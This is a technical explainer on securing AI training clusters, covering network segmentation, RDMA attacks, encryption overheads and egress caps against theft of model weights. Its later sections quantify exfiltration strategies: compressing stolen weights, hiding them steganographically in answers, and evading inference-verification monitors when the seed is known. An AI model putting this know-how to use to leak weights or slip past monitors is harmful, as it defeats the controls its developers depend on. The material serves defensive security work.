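Some developers train a single model on machines in different countries. In late 2024, Prime Intellect and its partners trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on up to 14 groups of processors across three continents. According to *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report* (Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues, 2024), all the machines joined one VPN through Tailscale, a service based on WireGuard. The VPN encrypted their traffic and gave them the private network that their communication software required.

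The links between sites were up to a thousand times slower than those inside a data centre, so each group computed alone for about 38 minutes (2,280 seconds) before exchanging results. With groups on all three continents, an exchange typically took 469 seconds. The share of time spent computing was therefore:

2,280 / (2,280 + 469) = 83%

Within the United States, the exchange took 103 seconds and the share was 96%. The VPN became a bottleneck, especially between continents. Jaghouar and colleagues concluded that software using public addresses would be faster, but it would need its own encryption and authentication to replace the VPN's.

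The VPN protected the run from outsiders but not from its participants, who were on an approved list. A group that joined late downloaded a complete copy of the model from another participant. This was acceptable because the developers planned to publish the weights, but a company that wanted to keep its weights secret would have to trust every site with them.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger run that anyone with suitable hardware could join. Participants exchanged updates through cloud storage instead of connecting to each other directly. To make this practical, the software sent only 64 of every 4,096 numbers in an update, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. This reduced every 4,096 numbers from 131,072 bits to 896, and an update for the whole 72-billion-weight model from 288 gigabytes to about 2. Since any participant might be hostile,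 a validator scored updates, partly by testing whether they improved the model, and chose which ones to include.

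## How can a training cluster be segmented without slowing it?

Engineers usually filter the traffic entering and leaving a training cluster but don't inspect the traffic between its machines, because there is too much of it for an ordinary firewall to read. To keep jobs or customers apart inside the cluster, they use simpler checks that switches and network cards can make at full speed.

### Too fast for a firewall

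Each of the example company's 128 training machines has eight GPUs (graphics processing units), the processors that do most of the computing. After every step, the GPUs combine their corrections to the weights, which are called gradients. According to *The Life of a Token* (2026), links between machines run at hundreds of gigabits per second. Ultra Ethernet is a new version of Ethernet for AI clusters and supercomputers. According to *Ultra Ethernet's Design Principles and Architectural Innovations* (2025), its first products run at 100 or 200 gigabits per second on each lane, and a link can combine several lanes.

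If each GPU has a 400-gigabit link, the cluster can send:

1,024 × 400 = 409,600 gigabits per second

The company would need 4,096 firewalls that each inspect 100 gigabits per second to keep up with that.

Training traffic comes in bursts, so a single step gives a better idea of the delay. Gradients for 70 billion weights take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. If every machine works on a full copy of the model, and they combine gradients by passing pieces around a ring, each machine sends almost twice that amount:

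2 × (127 / 128) × 140 = 278 gigabytes

Each machine can send its data for the exchange over its eight links in about 0.7 seconds. If all 128 machines had to share one 100-gigabit firewall, the exchange would take 47 minutes, and the GPUs would be mostly idle during that time.

A firewall program on each machine can't filter the RDMA (remote direct memory access) traffic that clusters use, although it would spread the load. With RDMA, one machine reads or writes another's memory without involving the other machine's operating system. A program first registers a block of memory with its network card and gives the partner machine a key to that block. The partner's card includes the key in its requests, and the receiving card checks the key and copies the data, in many clusters directly to or from the GPU's memory. The packets never pass through the operating system, where the firewall runs.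 *RoCE BALBOA* (2025), a paper on a programmable network card, points out that bypassing the operating system also bypasses all of its access controls.

*Securing High-Performance Data Transfers* (Bångsbo, Hersi and colleagues, 2026) measured a delay of 0.74 microseconds for RDMA between two servers, compared with 8.95 microseconds for ordinary network traffic. A firewall that added only 100 microseconds would make each short RDMA message take more than a hundred times as long.

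### Four networks for one cluster

*High-Performance Computing Security* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024, NIST SP 800-223) divides a supercomputer or large cluster into four zones. The computing zone runs the jobs, and the storage zone keeps the data. Users log in and transfer files through the access zone, the only one with a direct connection to outside networks. Administrators run the system from the management zone. At the example company, the server that accepts jobs shares a subnet with the computing machines, so the company would have to move it to an access zone to follow this design.

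Guo and colleagues also strongly recommend several physical networks, each connected only to the machines that need it. The company could build four:

| Network | What it carries | Who or what can use it | Main control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management | Settings, logs and remote power control | Administrators | No access for ordinary users |
| Storage | Training data and checkpoints | Computing machines and the two stores | Firewall with a short allowlist |
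| User | Job submissions and software packages | Job server, package mirror and computing machines | Firewall at the cluster's edge |
| GPU | Gradients | Computing machines | No route to any other network |

The firewalls on the storage and user networks have much less traffic to filter. If the company saves a 140-gigabyte checkpoint every 30 minutes, the average is 0.62 gigabits per second, which an ordinary firewall can handle. In the NIST guide, fast storage can share a network with the GPUs. The company keeps its storage separate because a firewall can't protect the weight store on a network too fast to filter.

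The management network needs the strictest rules. Administrators can use it to switch machines off or install a new operating system, even if the old one has stopped responding, and an intruder could do the same.

Separate networks do less to contain someone who already controls a computing machine. Guo and colleagues warn that, depending on the configuration, an administrator on one computing machine may effectively be an administrator on all of them. Many cluster file systems also rely on the connected machine to enforce permissions, so a hostile machine that attaches the file system can control all its data. The company should therefore give training jobs a service for saving checkpoints instead of attaching the weight store to the cluster as a shared disk.

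A companion document, SP 800-234, adapts 60 controls from NIST's general catalogue to these systems. Guo, Licata and colleagues (2026) published the final version in May. The draft from a year earlier, NIST's *High-Performance Computing Security Overlay* (2025), relaxes several requirements to preserve speed. It says that encrypting traffic inside the cluster may not be practical yet and suggests using private networks with no outside route instead. Users need multi-factor authentication to enter the system, but may then move between its machines without repeating it. The draft has stricter rules on access within the system. Users may access only the computing machines that the scheduler has assigned to them, and administrators should reach the management zone by a path that users don't share.

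The draft also suggests inspecting a copy of a large data flow while the original continues. This can reveal an attack, but the original data may arrive before the inspection finishes.

*Security requirements for an Artificial Intelligence Computing Platform* (2026), from the European telecommunications standards body ETSI, requires a platform to keep tenants out of each other's share of a GPU and to support separate traffic when people use GPUs remotely. It only recommends protecting the connection between a machine's main processor and its GPUs, and allows encryption, isolation or both, so a cluster could meet the specification with that connection unencrypted.

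### Partitions on the GPU network

Many clusters connect their machines with InfiniBand, a type of network built for supercomputers, which can be segmented into partitions. Oracle, which rents out large InfiniBand clusters, explains that every packet carries a 16-bit partition key. Fifteen bits identify the partition, which allows 32,768 values, and one bit marks the sender as a full or limited member. Limited members can communicate with full members of their partition but not with each other. A network card or switch can check the key without reading the rest of the packet.

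A central program, the subnet manager, assigns machines to partitions. Machines can't assign themselves, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *NVIDIA Quantum InfiniBand Automates Security for 10K GPUs*. NVIDIA, which makes InfiniBand equipment, recommends in its guidelines that each tenant have its own partition. It also recommends giving ordinary machines only limited membership in the default partition, since full membership would let tenants communicate with each other there.

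The example company could put 112 machines in a partition for its main training job and 16 in another for experiments. The number of ordered pairs that can communicate falls from 16,256 to:

112 × 111 + 16 × 15 = 12,672

This is a reduction of only 22%, but it removes every direct connection on the GPU network between the experiments and the main job. Moving a machine to another partition doesn't clean it, so the company should first reset the machine's GPUs, check its firmware (the built-in software that starts the hardware) and reboot it. Guo and colleagues recommend all three steps between jobs.

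Ethernet clusters can get similar separation from virtual networks. RoCE v2, the usual form of RDMA over Ethernet, puts each request inside an ordinary internet packet, so standard switches can route and filter it by address. Engineers can also give each tenant its own routing table. Switches can apply these filters and routing tables in hardware at full speed. Like InfiniBand partitions, these controls limit which machines can communicate but don't check whether a particular memory request is legitimate.

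Operators can also enforce the rules in the network card. Some cards, such as NVIDIA's BlueField, have their own processors and software, so the operator can keep control of the filter even if a tenant controls the machine's operating system. NVIDIA's *What Infrastructure Belongs in a Zero-Trust Multitenant AI Network?* (2026), a marketing page, recommends enforcing separation in the network itself and lists these cards among the equipment to buy. An intruder who gets into the card's software could still change its rules, so administrators should manage the cards through the management network.

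### Weak authentication in RDMA

NVIDIA's documentation describes InfiniBand's keys as access tokens that are not used for encryption. The keys give little protection against someone who can read or forge packets on the network.

In *ReDMArk*, Rothenberger, Taranov and colleagues (2021) showed that this was a practical problem. They found that RDMA's checks could fail to stop attackers on the network or on connected machines from gaining unauthorised access to memory or disrupting the service. Summarising the work, Taranov (2021) counts ten vulnerabilities, six attacks that the researchers carried out and eight possible remedies. The researchers said that operators could use these remedies in existing networks.

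*NeVerMore* (2022), a follow-up on storage systems, found that a program without administrator rights could sometimes forge RDMA traffic if it ran on the same machine as its victim. In one case this worked on a connection protected by IPsec, because a VPN tunnel doesn't protect against an attacker at one end. This is a good reason not to run two customers' jobs on one machine in a training cluster.

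In 2022, Xing, Hsu and colleagues presented Bedrock, which puts authentication, access control and logging into programmable switches. In their tests, these checks did not slow RDMA traffic, and the connected machines needed no changes. Ultra Ethernet goes further by defining a security layer that encrypts data, authenticates addresses and is meant to stop attackers from resending old packets.

These additions protect only the clusters that use them. Bångsbo and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that RDMA still had no built-in encryption or authentication. ReDMArk is five years old, and the specific attacks it describes may not work on current equipment. But an operator still has to add the missing protection, by choosing hardware that provides it or by keeping untrusted machines off the network.

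### Sharing a rented cluster

The users of a company's own GPU network are colleagues, but those sharing a rented cluster may be competitors or criminals, and each may have full control of the machines they rent. Oracle writes that InfiniBand lacked some of the controls needed for such tenants, so its engineers had to add them.

*Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (Nanos, Harshe and Bhatt, 2026) reports on tests of companies that mainly rent out GPUs. The research firm SemiAnalysis tested 32 clusters from 25 providers over four months, according to OneKey's *SemiAnalysis’ Neocloud Security Report Is a Warning for Crypto Infrastructure* (2026). Hedgehog, which sells software for cluster networks, summarises the findings that support its case for automation, including that some providers had set their InfiniBand keys incorrectly and that a single tenant on one cluster could see 532 machine names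 and network endpoints. This exposure shows that the boundary between tenants was incomplete, though not that the tenant could read other machines' memory.

On one provider's equipment, the testers also used a flaw that had been public for a year to escape a container and take control of the virtual machine running it. A network partition can isolate that virtual machine from other tenants' machines, but it can't protect another tenant's container on the same virtual machine.

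NVIDIA now offers preset security profiles for InfiniBand, including two for providers that rent out whole machines. NVIDIA says the profiles cut setup time from hours or days to minutes and keep checking the settings afterwards. This should prevent some manual errors.

Every network that a tenant uses needs the same boundary. Netris (2026), another vendor, lists Ethernet, InfiniBand and NVLink (the very fast connection between GPUs) as separate systems that an operator must configure consistently. If a provider moves a machine to a new customer but forgets to update its InfiniBand partition, the old customer may still be able to reach it over InfiniBand, even though the Ethernet rules are correct. Before uploading any weights, the example company could ask a provider to demonstrate that forbidden connections fail on each network.

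### Exposure between GPUs

NVLink connects GPUs inside one machine and, in newer systems, throughout a rack. NVIDIA's H100 GPU can exchange 900 gigabytes per second over it, counting both directions, which is nine times what a 400-gigabit network link can carry. This traffic doesn't cross the cluster's ordinary switches, and firewalls can't inspect it.

*CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) warns that a customer who rents one GPU might be able to read the memory of another customer's GPU on the same fabric, or intercept its traffic, without running anything on the other customer's machine. The paper focuses on finished models that answer users' questions, because their weights stay unchanged in GPU memory for long periods.

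Their evidence for this danger is thin. They cite ReDMArk, which studied RDMA networks, but don't test an attack from one GPU to another. Instead, they test an attack that copies GPU memory from outside the serving software, and emulate one that records traffic between a machine's main processor and its GPU.

The memory attack rebuilt parts of a model of up to 11 gigabytes in about eight hours, because common software places weights in long, orderly blocks. The same researchers' defence, CloakLM, scatters the blocks and periodically moves them. With CloakLM, the attack couldn't rebuild even 64 megabytes in the same time. CloakLM had no measurable effect on the speed of answers when it moved the blocks rarely, but the models took 9 to 36 seconds longer to load.

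CloakLM makes stolen memory harder to interpret, but it doesn't stop anyone from copying that memory. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who can read the map of where the blocks went could defeat it, and they leave training for future work. The example company would get more reliable protection by renting whole racks, so that no other customer shares its NVLink connections.

### What encryption costs

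Encryption would protect gradients and weights from someone who taps a cable or controls a switch. The cost depends heavily on where it happens.

| What the system encrypts | Type of evidence | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training traffic among four GPUs, default settings | Measurement, January 2025 | Training takes 8.68 times as long on average, and 41.64 times at worst |
| The same traffic, after tuning | Measurement, January 2025 | 3.03 times as long |
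| Training traffic between two GPUs, after tuning | Measurement, January 2025 | 1.62 times as long |
| RDMA packets, in a programmable switch | Measurement, May 2026 | At most 1.9 gigabits per second, compared with 37.2 for plain RDMA |
| All NVLink traffic of an H100 | Estimate, June 2025 | About 3% of the GPU's computing power |

*Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) measured how much confidential computing slows training. In confidential computing, the hardware runs a program in a protected area that the machine's owner can't read. The training software splits gradients into many small pieces, and the GPUs have to encrypt and authenticate each one. The number of these operations also grows with the number of GPUs. Sending fewer, larger pieces removed most of the extra time, but a job that takes 30 days without confidential computing would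 still have taken about 91 days on four GPUs.

These figures may overstate the slowdown on newer hardware. Jain and colleagues cite a delay of about 10 to 20% for confidential computing when a model answers questions, though this involves much less communication than training. They also note that NVIDIA's latest systems extend the protected area to a full rack. That protection doesn't cover the InfiniBand or Ethernet links between racks, which a large cluster also needs to protect.

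The switch in Bångsbo and colleagues' experiment had no encryption hardware, so it had to send each packet through its circuits ten times for every 16 bytes, or 80 times for a 128-byte packet. It also used a simple encryption mode that left identical blocks identical after encryption, and it didn't protect against altered packets. The experiment mainly shows that a general-purpose switch is the wrong place to encrypt traffic. Some expensive network cards can encrypt RDMA traffic themselves.

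The 3% estimate in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that the arithmetic of encryption isn't the main obstacle. It assumes about 75 operations per byte and a chip working at its peak rate:

(900 × 10⁹ × 75) / (1.98 × 10¹⁵) = 3.4%

A GPU couldn't encrypt data at its peak rate, because that rate applies to the matrix arithmetic used in training. But a chip designer could add dedicated encryption circuits, which would avoid most of the delays measured in 2025.

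For now, the company can encrypt the connections to its data and weight stores with TLS, since they carry far less traffic than the GPU network. If it owns the building and nobody else uses the GPU network, it can reasonably leave the gradients unencrypted there. If those links ran through another organisation's rooms, it would need network cards that encrypt traffic.

### A separate path for large datasets

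Research laboratories have a similar problem at the edge of the cluster when they exchange large datasets. Firewalls designed for thousands of small connections can drop packets when one very large transfer arrives in bursts. TCP, the protocol that most file transfers use, treats lost packets as a sign of congestion and slows down. A standard approximation for older versions of TCP is:

speed ≈ packet size / (round-trip time × √loss rate)

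Suppose the example company buys a 10-terabyte dataset from a distant supplier. Packets carry 1,460 bytes of data, a round trip takes 50 milliseconds, and the firewall drops one packet in 10,000. The formula gives about 23 megabits per second, so the transfer would take 40 days. On a 10-gigabit link with no packet loss, it would take a little over two hours. Newer versions of TCP recover faster, and transfer programs can open many connections at once, but avoiding the losses works better.

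A Science DMZ is a separate part of the network for these transfers. According to Guo and colleagues, supercomputing centres often use this design for their transfer machines because a firewall could slow the transfers. The transfer machines sit near the outside connection and run little besides transfer software. A router filters their traffic by address and port, which it can do at full speed. Email, web browsing and other office traffic still go through the ordinary firewall.

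This gives up less security than it may seem to, because a transfer machine needs only a few rules, while a general firewall must handle hundreds of programs. The company could accept connections only from the supplier's address on one port, and monitor a copy of the traffic for signs of an attack. After the transfer, it can compare each file's checksum (a short number calculated from the contents) with the supplier's list and scan the files for malware. A checksum reveals changes made during the transfer, but not false data that the supplier included from the start.

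The transfer machine should have its own public access zone. After the checks, one of the company's collectors can fetch the files and write them to the data store. The transfer machine must have no route to the weight store, because a link that can bring in 10 terabytes in two hours could send out the 140-gigabyte model in under two minutes.

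## Can limits on outgoing traffic stop the theft of model weights?

A cap on outgoing traffic can slow the theft of a large model, but it can't make theft impossible. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, while a typical answer is a few kilobytes of text. A company can therefore set the cap high enough for answers but too low for the weights to be copied out quickly. The theft would then take days or months, giving defenders time to notice it.

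### How long a theft takes

A model with a trillion 16-bit weights takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. A connection that carries 1 gigabit per second can send it in 16,000 seconds, about 4.4 hours. A cap of 10 megabits per second would lengthen the transfer to 18.5 days.

Suppose also that the defenders have a 5% chance of detecting the theft on any given day. The thief's chance of finishing first is:

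0.95^18.5 = 39%

But thieves can compress the weights before sending them. A copy one sixteenth the size takes 28 hours to send, and the chance of success rises to 94%.

| Cap per second | Time for the full weights | Thief's chance | Time for a copy 1/16 the size | Thief's chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit | 4.4 hours | 99% | 17 minutes | Over 99.9% |
| 10 megabits | 18.5 days | 39% | 28 hours | 94% |
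| 1 megabit | 185 days | Under 0.01% | 11.6 days | 55% |

These times assume that the thief gets the entire connection. Someone would notice if every customer stopped getting answers, so a careful thief can use only the spare capacity. If customers' answers fill 8 of the 10 megabits, even the compressed copy takes almost six days.

The example company has a smaller model and gets less protection. If it answers a million questions a day with about 2,000 bytes of text each, it sends 2 gigabytes a day, an average of 0.19 megabits per second. It could cap the inference servers' outgoing traffic at 1 megabit per second and still have room for busy hours. At that speed, sending out its 140-gigabyte model would take 13 days, but sending a copy one sixteenth the size would take 19 hours.

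### From a proposal to a draft standard

*Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (Greenblatt, 2024) proposed limiting the total amount of data that leaves the inference servers, so that even an attacker who controlled them completely couldn't get the weights out. This requires the total size of the model's answers over its working life to be not much larger than the weights.

Greenblatt had an economic reason to expect this. If a model is going to write far more text than it read in training, its developer would usually do better to spend more on training a better model. Under a common rule of thumb, developers train on about 20 tokens of text for every weight. Greenblatt concluded that a company's best model might write about as many tokens as it has weights, to within a factor of ten or so. A token and a weight each take up about two bytes, so the model's total output would be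 similar in size to its weights.

Greenblatt suggested gaining some margin by compressing the answers before they leave, perhaps to as little as 0.1 bits per token. If the trillion-weight model wrote ten trillion tokens in its lifetime, the compressed answers would total 125 gigabytes, one sixteenth the size of its weights. A thief who could compress the weights sixteenfold could still just fit them within a limit of that size.

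Greenblatt gave the plan a 25% chance of cheaply ensuring that attackers couldn't take the weights without physically entering the data centre, and a 60% chance of being at least a useful line of defence. In a later note, Greenblatt found the plan somewhat less compelling because developers had begun to favour smaller models. These models often write long chains of reasoning, but developers don't have to send that reasoning to customers, which partly offsets the drawback of smaller models.

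Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, introduced preliminary limits on outgoing traffic in May 2025. Its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes these egress bandwidth controls as experimental and lists them among more than 100 new controls. They restrict the flow of data out of the environments that hold weights, and security systems can block traffic when they detect unusual bandwidth use. Anthropic said in its announcement that it expected the limits to become low enough "over time" to make undetected theft very difficult, even for an attacker who had otherwise broken in. Setting the limits had already helped Anthropic in another way, by requiring it to find out what data was leaving its systems and why.

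Anthropic designed this set of protections against criminals, corporate spies and other non-state attackers. It excluded employees with access to the systems that process weights, as well as state hackers who specifically target the company. In a risk report of February 2026, Anthropic said only that the limits make the theft of "multi-terabyte model weights" slower and easier to detect. By August it had also set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Anthropic withholds some details of its protections to avoid helping attackers. These accounts don't give the size of the caps, so outsiders can't calculate how long a theft would take.

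The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026) describes what a company would need to reach SL5, RAND's highest security level. It builds on NIST's catalogue and requires a cap on the rate of outgoing data under control SC-7(10), which covers the prevention of exfiltration. The machines that can read the weights sit in "weight enclaves", inside a network with no outside connections, and hardware limits how fast data can leave each enclave. A hardware limit is safer than a setting in a firewall's software, which an intruder might change.

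The draft lets each organisation choose a speed limit based on the size of its model and the attackers it expects. Thiergart and colleagues' main assumption is that the model is much larger than the outputs that need to leave the enclave, and they say an organisation that can't meet this condition needs other controls. It can reduce the outputs by removing the model's reasoning from its answers, sending summaries of results, or moving data-heavy systems into the enclave.

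The draft requires any transfer too large for the cap to be made on encrypted physical media. The example company currently needs 112 seconds to send its model to the second data centre. Under a cap of 1 megabit per second, having an employee carry the model there on an encrypted disk would be much faster than sending it over the network.

### Making the answers smaller

A company can't set the cap below what its customers need. *Text compression can help secure model weights* (Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues, 2026) estimates that OpenAI produces about a terabyte of text a day and that a leading model is about a terabyte in size. With a cap at that level, a thief who used the whole connection could take the model in a day. A reader of the article estimated 1 to 10 terabytes for both the daily text from each data centre and the size of a model. These figures are rough, but they suggest that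 a large provider has much less room to limit traffic than the example company.

Compressing the answers would allow a lower cap. A small language model can do this well because it predicts which token comes next, and predictable tokens take very little space. The number of bits needed for a token to which the model gave probability p is:

bits = −log₂(p)

A token that the small model gave a 90% probability takes 0.15 bits, while one given 1% takes 6.6 bits. The receiving computer uses the same small model to recover the exact text. The cap doesn't protect the copy on that computer, so the small model should be one whose theft would do the company little harm.

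A general-purpose small model compressed chatbots' answers from real conversations to 18% of their original size. Versions trained on particular topics reached 9%, which would extend the delay from one day to 11. If a token averages four characters, 9% is nearly 3 bits per token, still about thirty times Greenblatt's optimistic figure.

Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues achieved greater compression by not preserving the exact wording. When they asked the model to restate its answers to mathematics and programming problems as briefly as possible, the compressed text was about 3% of the original size, enough to delay theft by 33 days. In a more extreme method, a small model attempts a problem and asks a large one ten yes-or-no questions, so the large model sends only ten bits. This corrected 23 to 72% of the small model's failures on easier tests and 7 to 38% on harder ones. The researchers say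 the method isn't ready for real use.

### Making the stolen weights smaller

Thieves can compress models too. Companies routinely do this to make models cheaper to run, but they need the compressed version to work well immediately, while a thief can accept a damaged copy and repair it later with more training.

Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, tested how far compression could go. They compressed Qwen2-1.5B, a small open model, and then trained the compressed version on a billion tokens, about 0.01% of the data used to create the original. They measured the results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores about 25%.

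| Version of Qwen2-1.5B | Bits per weight | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 16 | 56.5 |
| Lightly compressed | 2.03 | 55.5 |
| More compressed | 1.15 | 54.9 |
| Most compressed | 0.58 | 48.4 |
| Random weights with the same extra training | Not compressed | 25.6 |

The last row shows that the extra training didn't supply the model's knowledge. At 1.15 bits per weight, the model lost only 1.6 points. The paper calls this sixteenfold compression, although 16 divided by 1.15 is about 14.

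The results for a larger model, Qwen2-7B, were less favourable to thieves. Its score fell from 70.5 to 48.5 at about 1.5 bits per weight, and by 5 points at 3 bits. It received only a twentieth as much extra training, so more training might have closed some of the gap.

Brown and colleagues also suggest that thieves might be able to compress Llama-3-70B, a much larger open model, by a factor of 160. They extrapolated this figure from how closely the decompressed weights matched the originals, without fully testing what the compressed model could still do. MMLU is also an old and fairly narrow test. Compression may damage a model's ability to carry out long tasks more than its ability to answer multiple-choice questions, and the ability to carry out long tasks is much of what makes a current model worth stealing.

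Defenders could try to make weights harder to compress. Brown and colleagues trained a model with a penalty for regular patterns in its weights, but this made it only 3 to 10% harder to compress. They also tried rearranging the weights periodically so that fragments stolen on different days wouldn't fit together. In their tests, an attacker could easily work around this for a single layer, though recovering the whole model seemed much harder.

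The researchers had more success with a hidden watermark, a small pattern in the weights that records which server a copy came from and when. Adding it to one layer took a tenth of a second, and they could still read it after further training. A watermark can help a company recognise a stolen model and find the leak, but it doesn't slow the theft. They didn't test whether a thief could deliberately remove it.

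### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

If a gateway checks that everything leaving the inference servers looks like an answer to a customer, a thief who controls a server has to hide the weights inside such answers. Hiding data in innocent-looking messages is called steganography. Brown and colleagues assume that the thief collects the answers through fake customer accounts, and they estimate the time in days as:

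T = (M × c) / (E × N × s)

Here M is the model's size in bits, E is the number of bits the service sends each user per day, N is the number of accounts the thief controls, and s is the share of each answer that can carry hidden data. The paper describes c as a reduction in size, but in this formula c has to be the fraction left after compression, such as 1/32.

They assume a model of 1.8 trillion weights (2.88 × 10¹³ bits), 200,000 fake accounts and a hidden share of one tenth. A user who reads ten pages of text a day receives 240,000 bits, so the theft takes:

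(2.88 × 10¹³ / 32) / (240,000 × 200,000 × 0.1) = 188 days

The time falls sharply if the service also sends images, speech or video.

| What each user receives per day | Uncompressed weights | Weights at 1/32 of their size |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 16 years | 188 days |
| Text and one image | 118 days | 3.7 days |
| Text, one image and 30 minutes of speech | 5.9 days | 4.5 hours |
| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 3.7 hours | 7 minutes |

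If the chance of detection is 0.1% per day, the thief in the text-only case succeeds 83% of the time with compressed weights and 0.2% of the time with uncompressed weights.

Several of these assumptions favour the thief. Compression to 1/32 leaves half a bit per weight, which is less than Brown and colleagues tried on Qwen2-1.5B, a model that had already lost 8 points at 0.58 bits. The assumptions also keep the chance of detection constant however much the thief sends, although 200,000 fake accounts would probably be easier to notice than 200. Brown and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that compressing the weights on a hijacked server uses computing power, which the defenders might notice.

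The effect of video is hard to dispute, though, because the service has to send much more data. Brown and colleagues suggest keeping the language model on separate servers from the programs that produce images, sound and video. The language model's servers would then need to send only text, so the company could set a low limit on their outgoing traffic. The video model's servers would still need a high limit, which would protect that model's weights less.

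### Checking answers by recomputing them

Besides capping how much a server sends, a company can check whether the server is sending what the model wrote. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token and then picks one using a random number, which the computer generates from a starting value called a seed. If the company fixes the seed in advance, a second server with the same model can work out which token should have come next. A thief who hides data in an answer has to change some of the tokens, and the second server can detect the differences.

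*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) develops this method, called inference verification. Checking an answer takes less computing than generating it because the second server can process all the tokens at once, which is typically 3 to 10 times as fast. But two uncompromised servers don't always produce the same tokens, because small rounding differences between processors can change the result when two tokens are almost equally likely to be chosen. The method therefore has to tolerate some mismatches, and a thief can hide data among them.

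Researchers calculated that a thief could use less than 0.5% of the traffic from Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion weights, for hidden data. This slows the theft by a factor of more than 200, so a 1-terabyte model that could otherwise be stolen in a day would take more than 200 days.

The paper gives the false-alarm rate as less than 1% in one place and 0.01% in another. The difference matters because the method judges individual tokens. If errors are independent and an answer has 500 tokens, a rate of 0.01% would flag about 5% of honest answers, while a rate of 1% would flag nearly all of them.

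The method also requires a checking server that the attacker doesn't control. Rinberg and colleagues propose running it on separate, isolated hardware and software. The server needs its own copy of the weights, so the company has one more machine to protect.

A patient thief may leave too little evidence in any one answer, so a company may need to test for theft repeatedly as answers accumulate. But if it repeats an ordinary statistical test after every answer, it will eventually get a false alarm. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, October 2026) describes a test that a company can check after every answer, indefinitely, while keeping the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 1%.

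The test looks for mismatches that rounding can't easily explain, and first measures how often they occur in honest answers. Suppose the measured limit is 10%. The evidence of a leak starts at 1. At the test's most sensitive setting, an answer with a suspicious mismatch multiplies the evidence by 5.5, and an answer without one halves it. For honest traffic, the average multiplier is:

0.1 × 5.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 1

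The evidence therefore doesn't grow on average, and it has at most a 1 in 200 chance of ever reaching the alarm threshold of 200. The other half of the 1% allows for a mistake in the initial measurement. If a leak raised the share of suspicious answers to 50%, the evidence would typically pass 200 after about eleven answers. The real test runs seven versions with different definitions of a suspicious mismatch and averages them.

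The researchers tried the test on four models, using 1,000 simulated streams of 250 answers for each attack. It caught every attacker who didn't know the seed, usually within 6 to 14 answers, and never raised a false alarm. Attackers who knew the seed could imitate honest mismatches more closely, and the test often missed them. The next table shows the share of these attacks that the test detected at three speeds.

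| Model | Slowest leak | Middle | Fastest leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0% at 0.007 bits per token | 46% at 0.018 | 100% at 0.036 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0% at 0.010 | 0% at 0.024 | 2% at 0.046 |
| Qwen3-32B | 6% at 0.010 | 100% at 0.026 | 100% at 0.047 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0% at 0.007 | 0% at 0.017 | 0% at 0.030 |

Outputs from uncompromised servers differed more often with OLMoE-1B-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, which made it easier for a thief to hide stolen data. A company therefore has to measure how often outputs differ on its own system, and repeat the measurement whenever the model, the software or the kind of questions it receives changes.

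Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues also tested the earlier method by raising an alarm at the first token it classed as dangerous. The method missed every attacker who didn't know the seed and raised false alarms in every honest stream. They chose the first-token rule themselves because the earlier paper doesn't specify how to combine judgements over time, so the comparison may be a little unfair to the earlier method.

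Even the undetected leaks are very slow. At 0.03 bits per token, a 1-terabyte model would need about 260 trillion tokens, or 16 trillion if the thief compressed it sixteenfold. A comment on *How would you steal model weights out of a datacenter* estimates that a thief who could use every bit of every token would pay $1.4 million for a 1-terabyte model, at $25 per million tokens. That estimate mixes up bytes and bits, and the correct figure is about $11 million. At 0.03 bits per token, the price would be $6.6 billion, or about $400 million for the compressed copy. A thief who could read other customers' answers, for example in the company's logs, wouldn't have to pay for these tokens.

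Keri Warr, who worked on both papers, works at Anthropic, which is now trying the approach. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, updated on October 19, 2026, reports a prototype that runs on the company's live service and checks that answers come from a particular set of weights. Anthropic also signs all its internal token traffic, which has so far revealed one rare and harmless fault. The roadmap doesn't include detection rates.

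### What fits under the cap

A low cap does almost nothing to protect short secrets. A 256-bit key passes through a 1-megabit-per-second connection in less than a thousandth of a second. Even at 0.03 bits per token, leaking the key through a model's answers takes only about 8,500 tokens, or about 17 answers of 500 tokens each. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that their test doesn't prevent such leaks.

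Someone with a stolen key can also use a model without having its weights. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain a key to Anthropic's models, including Mythos Preview, one of its most capable. The opening lasted several weeks, and Anthropic closed it the day the company learned of it. Nobody took any weights. A company can't cancel a stolen copy of the weights the way it can cancel a stolen key.

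Some weights are also small enough to steal quickly. Many companies adapt an open model by training a small add-on, often 10 to 200 megabytes, which may be the only secret part. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues estimate that a team of about 20 people receives 0.7 gigabytes of output a day. If outgoing traffic were capped at that level, an attacker could steal the add-on in 20 minutes to 7 hours.

Distillation, which means training a new model on another model's answers, doesn't require the weights. It uses answers that the system is supposed to send out. Because of distillation, the SL5 draft lists a model's outputs among the assets to protect. Brown and colleagues note that distilled models usually perform much worse than the originals, so a thief still has reason to want the weights.

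A cap also fails if it covers only one of many exits. Rinberg and colleagues give the example of an attacker who controls 10,000 servers and takes one ten-thousandth of the model from each. For the 2-terabyte model, that is 200 megabytes per server. If each server had its own cap of 10 megabits per second, the attacker could copy the whole model in less than three minutes. The company has to limit the combined traffic at a point that all of it passes through.

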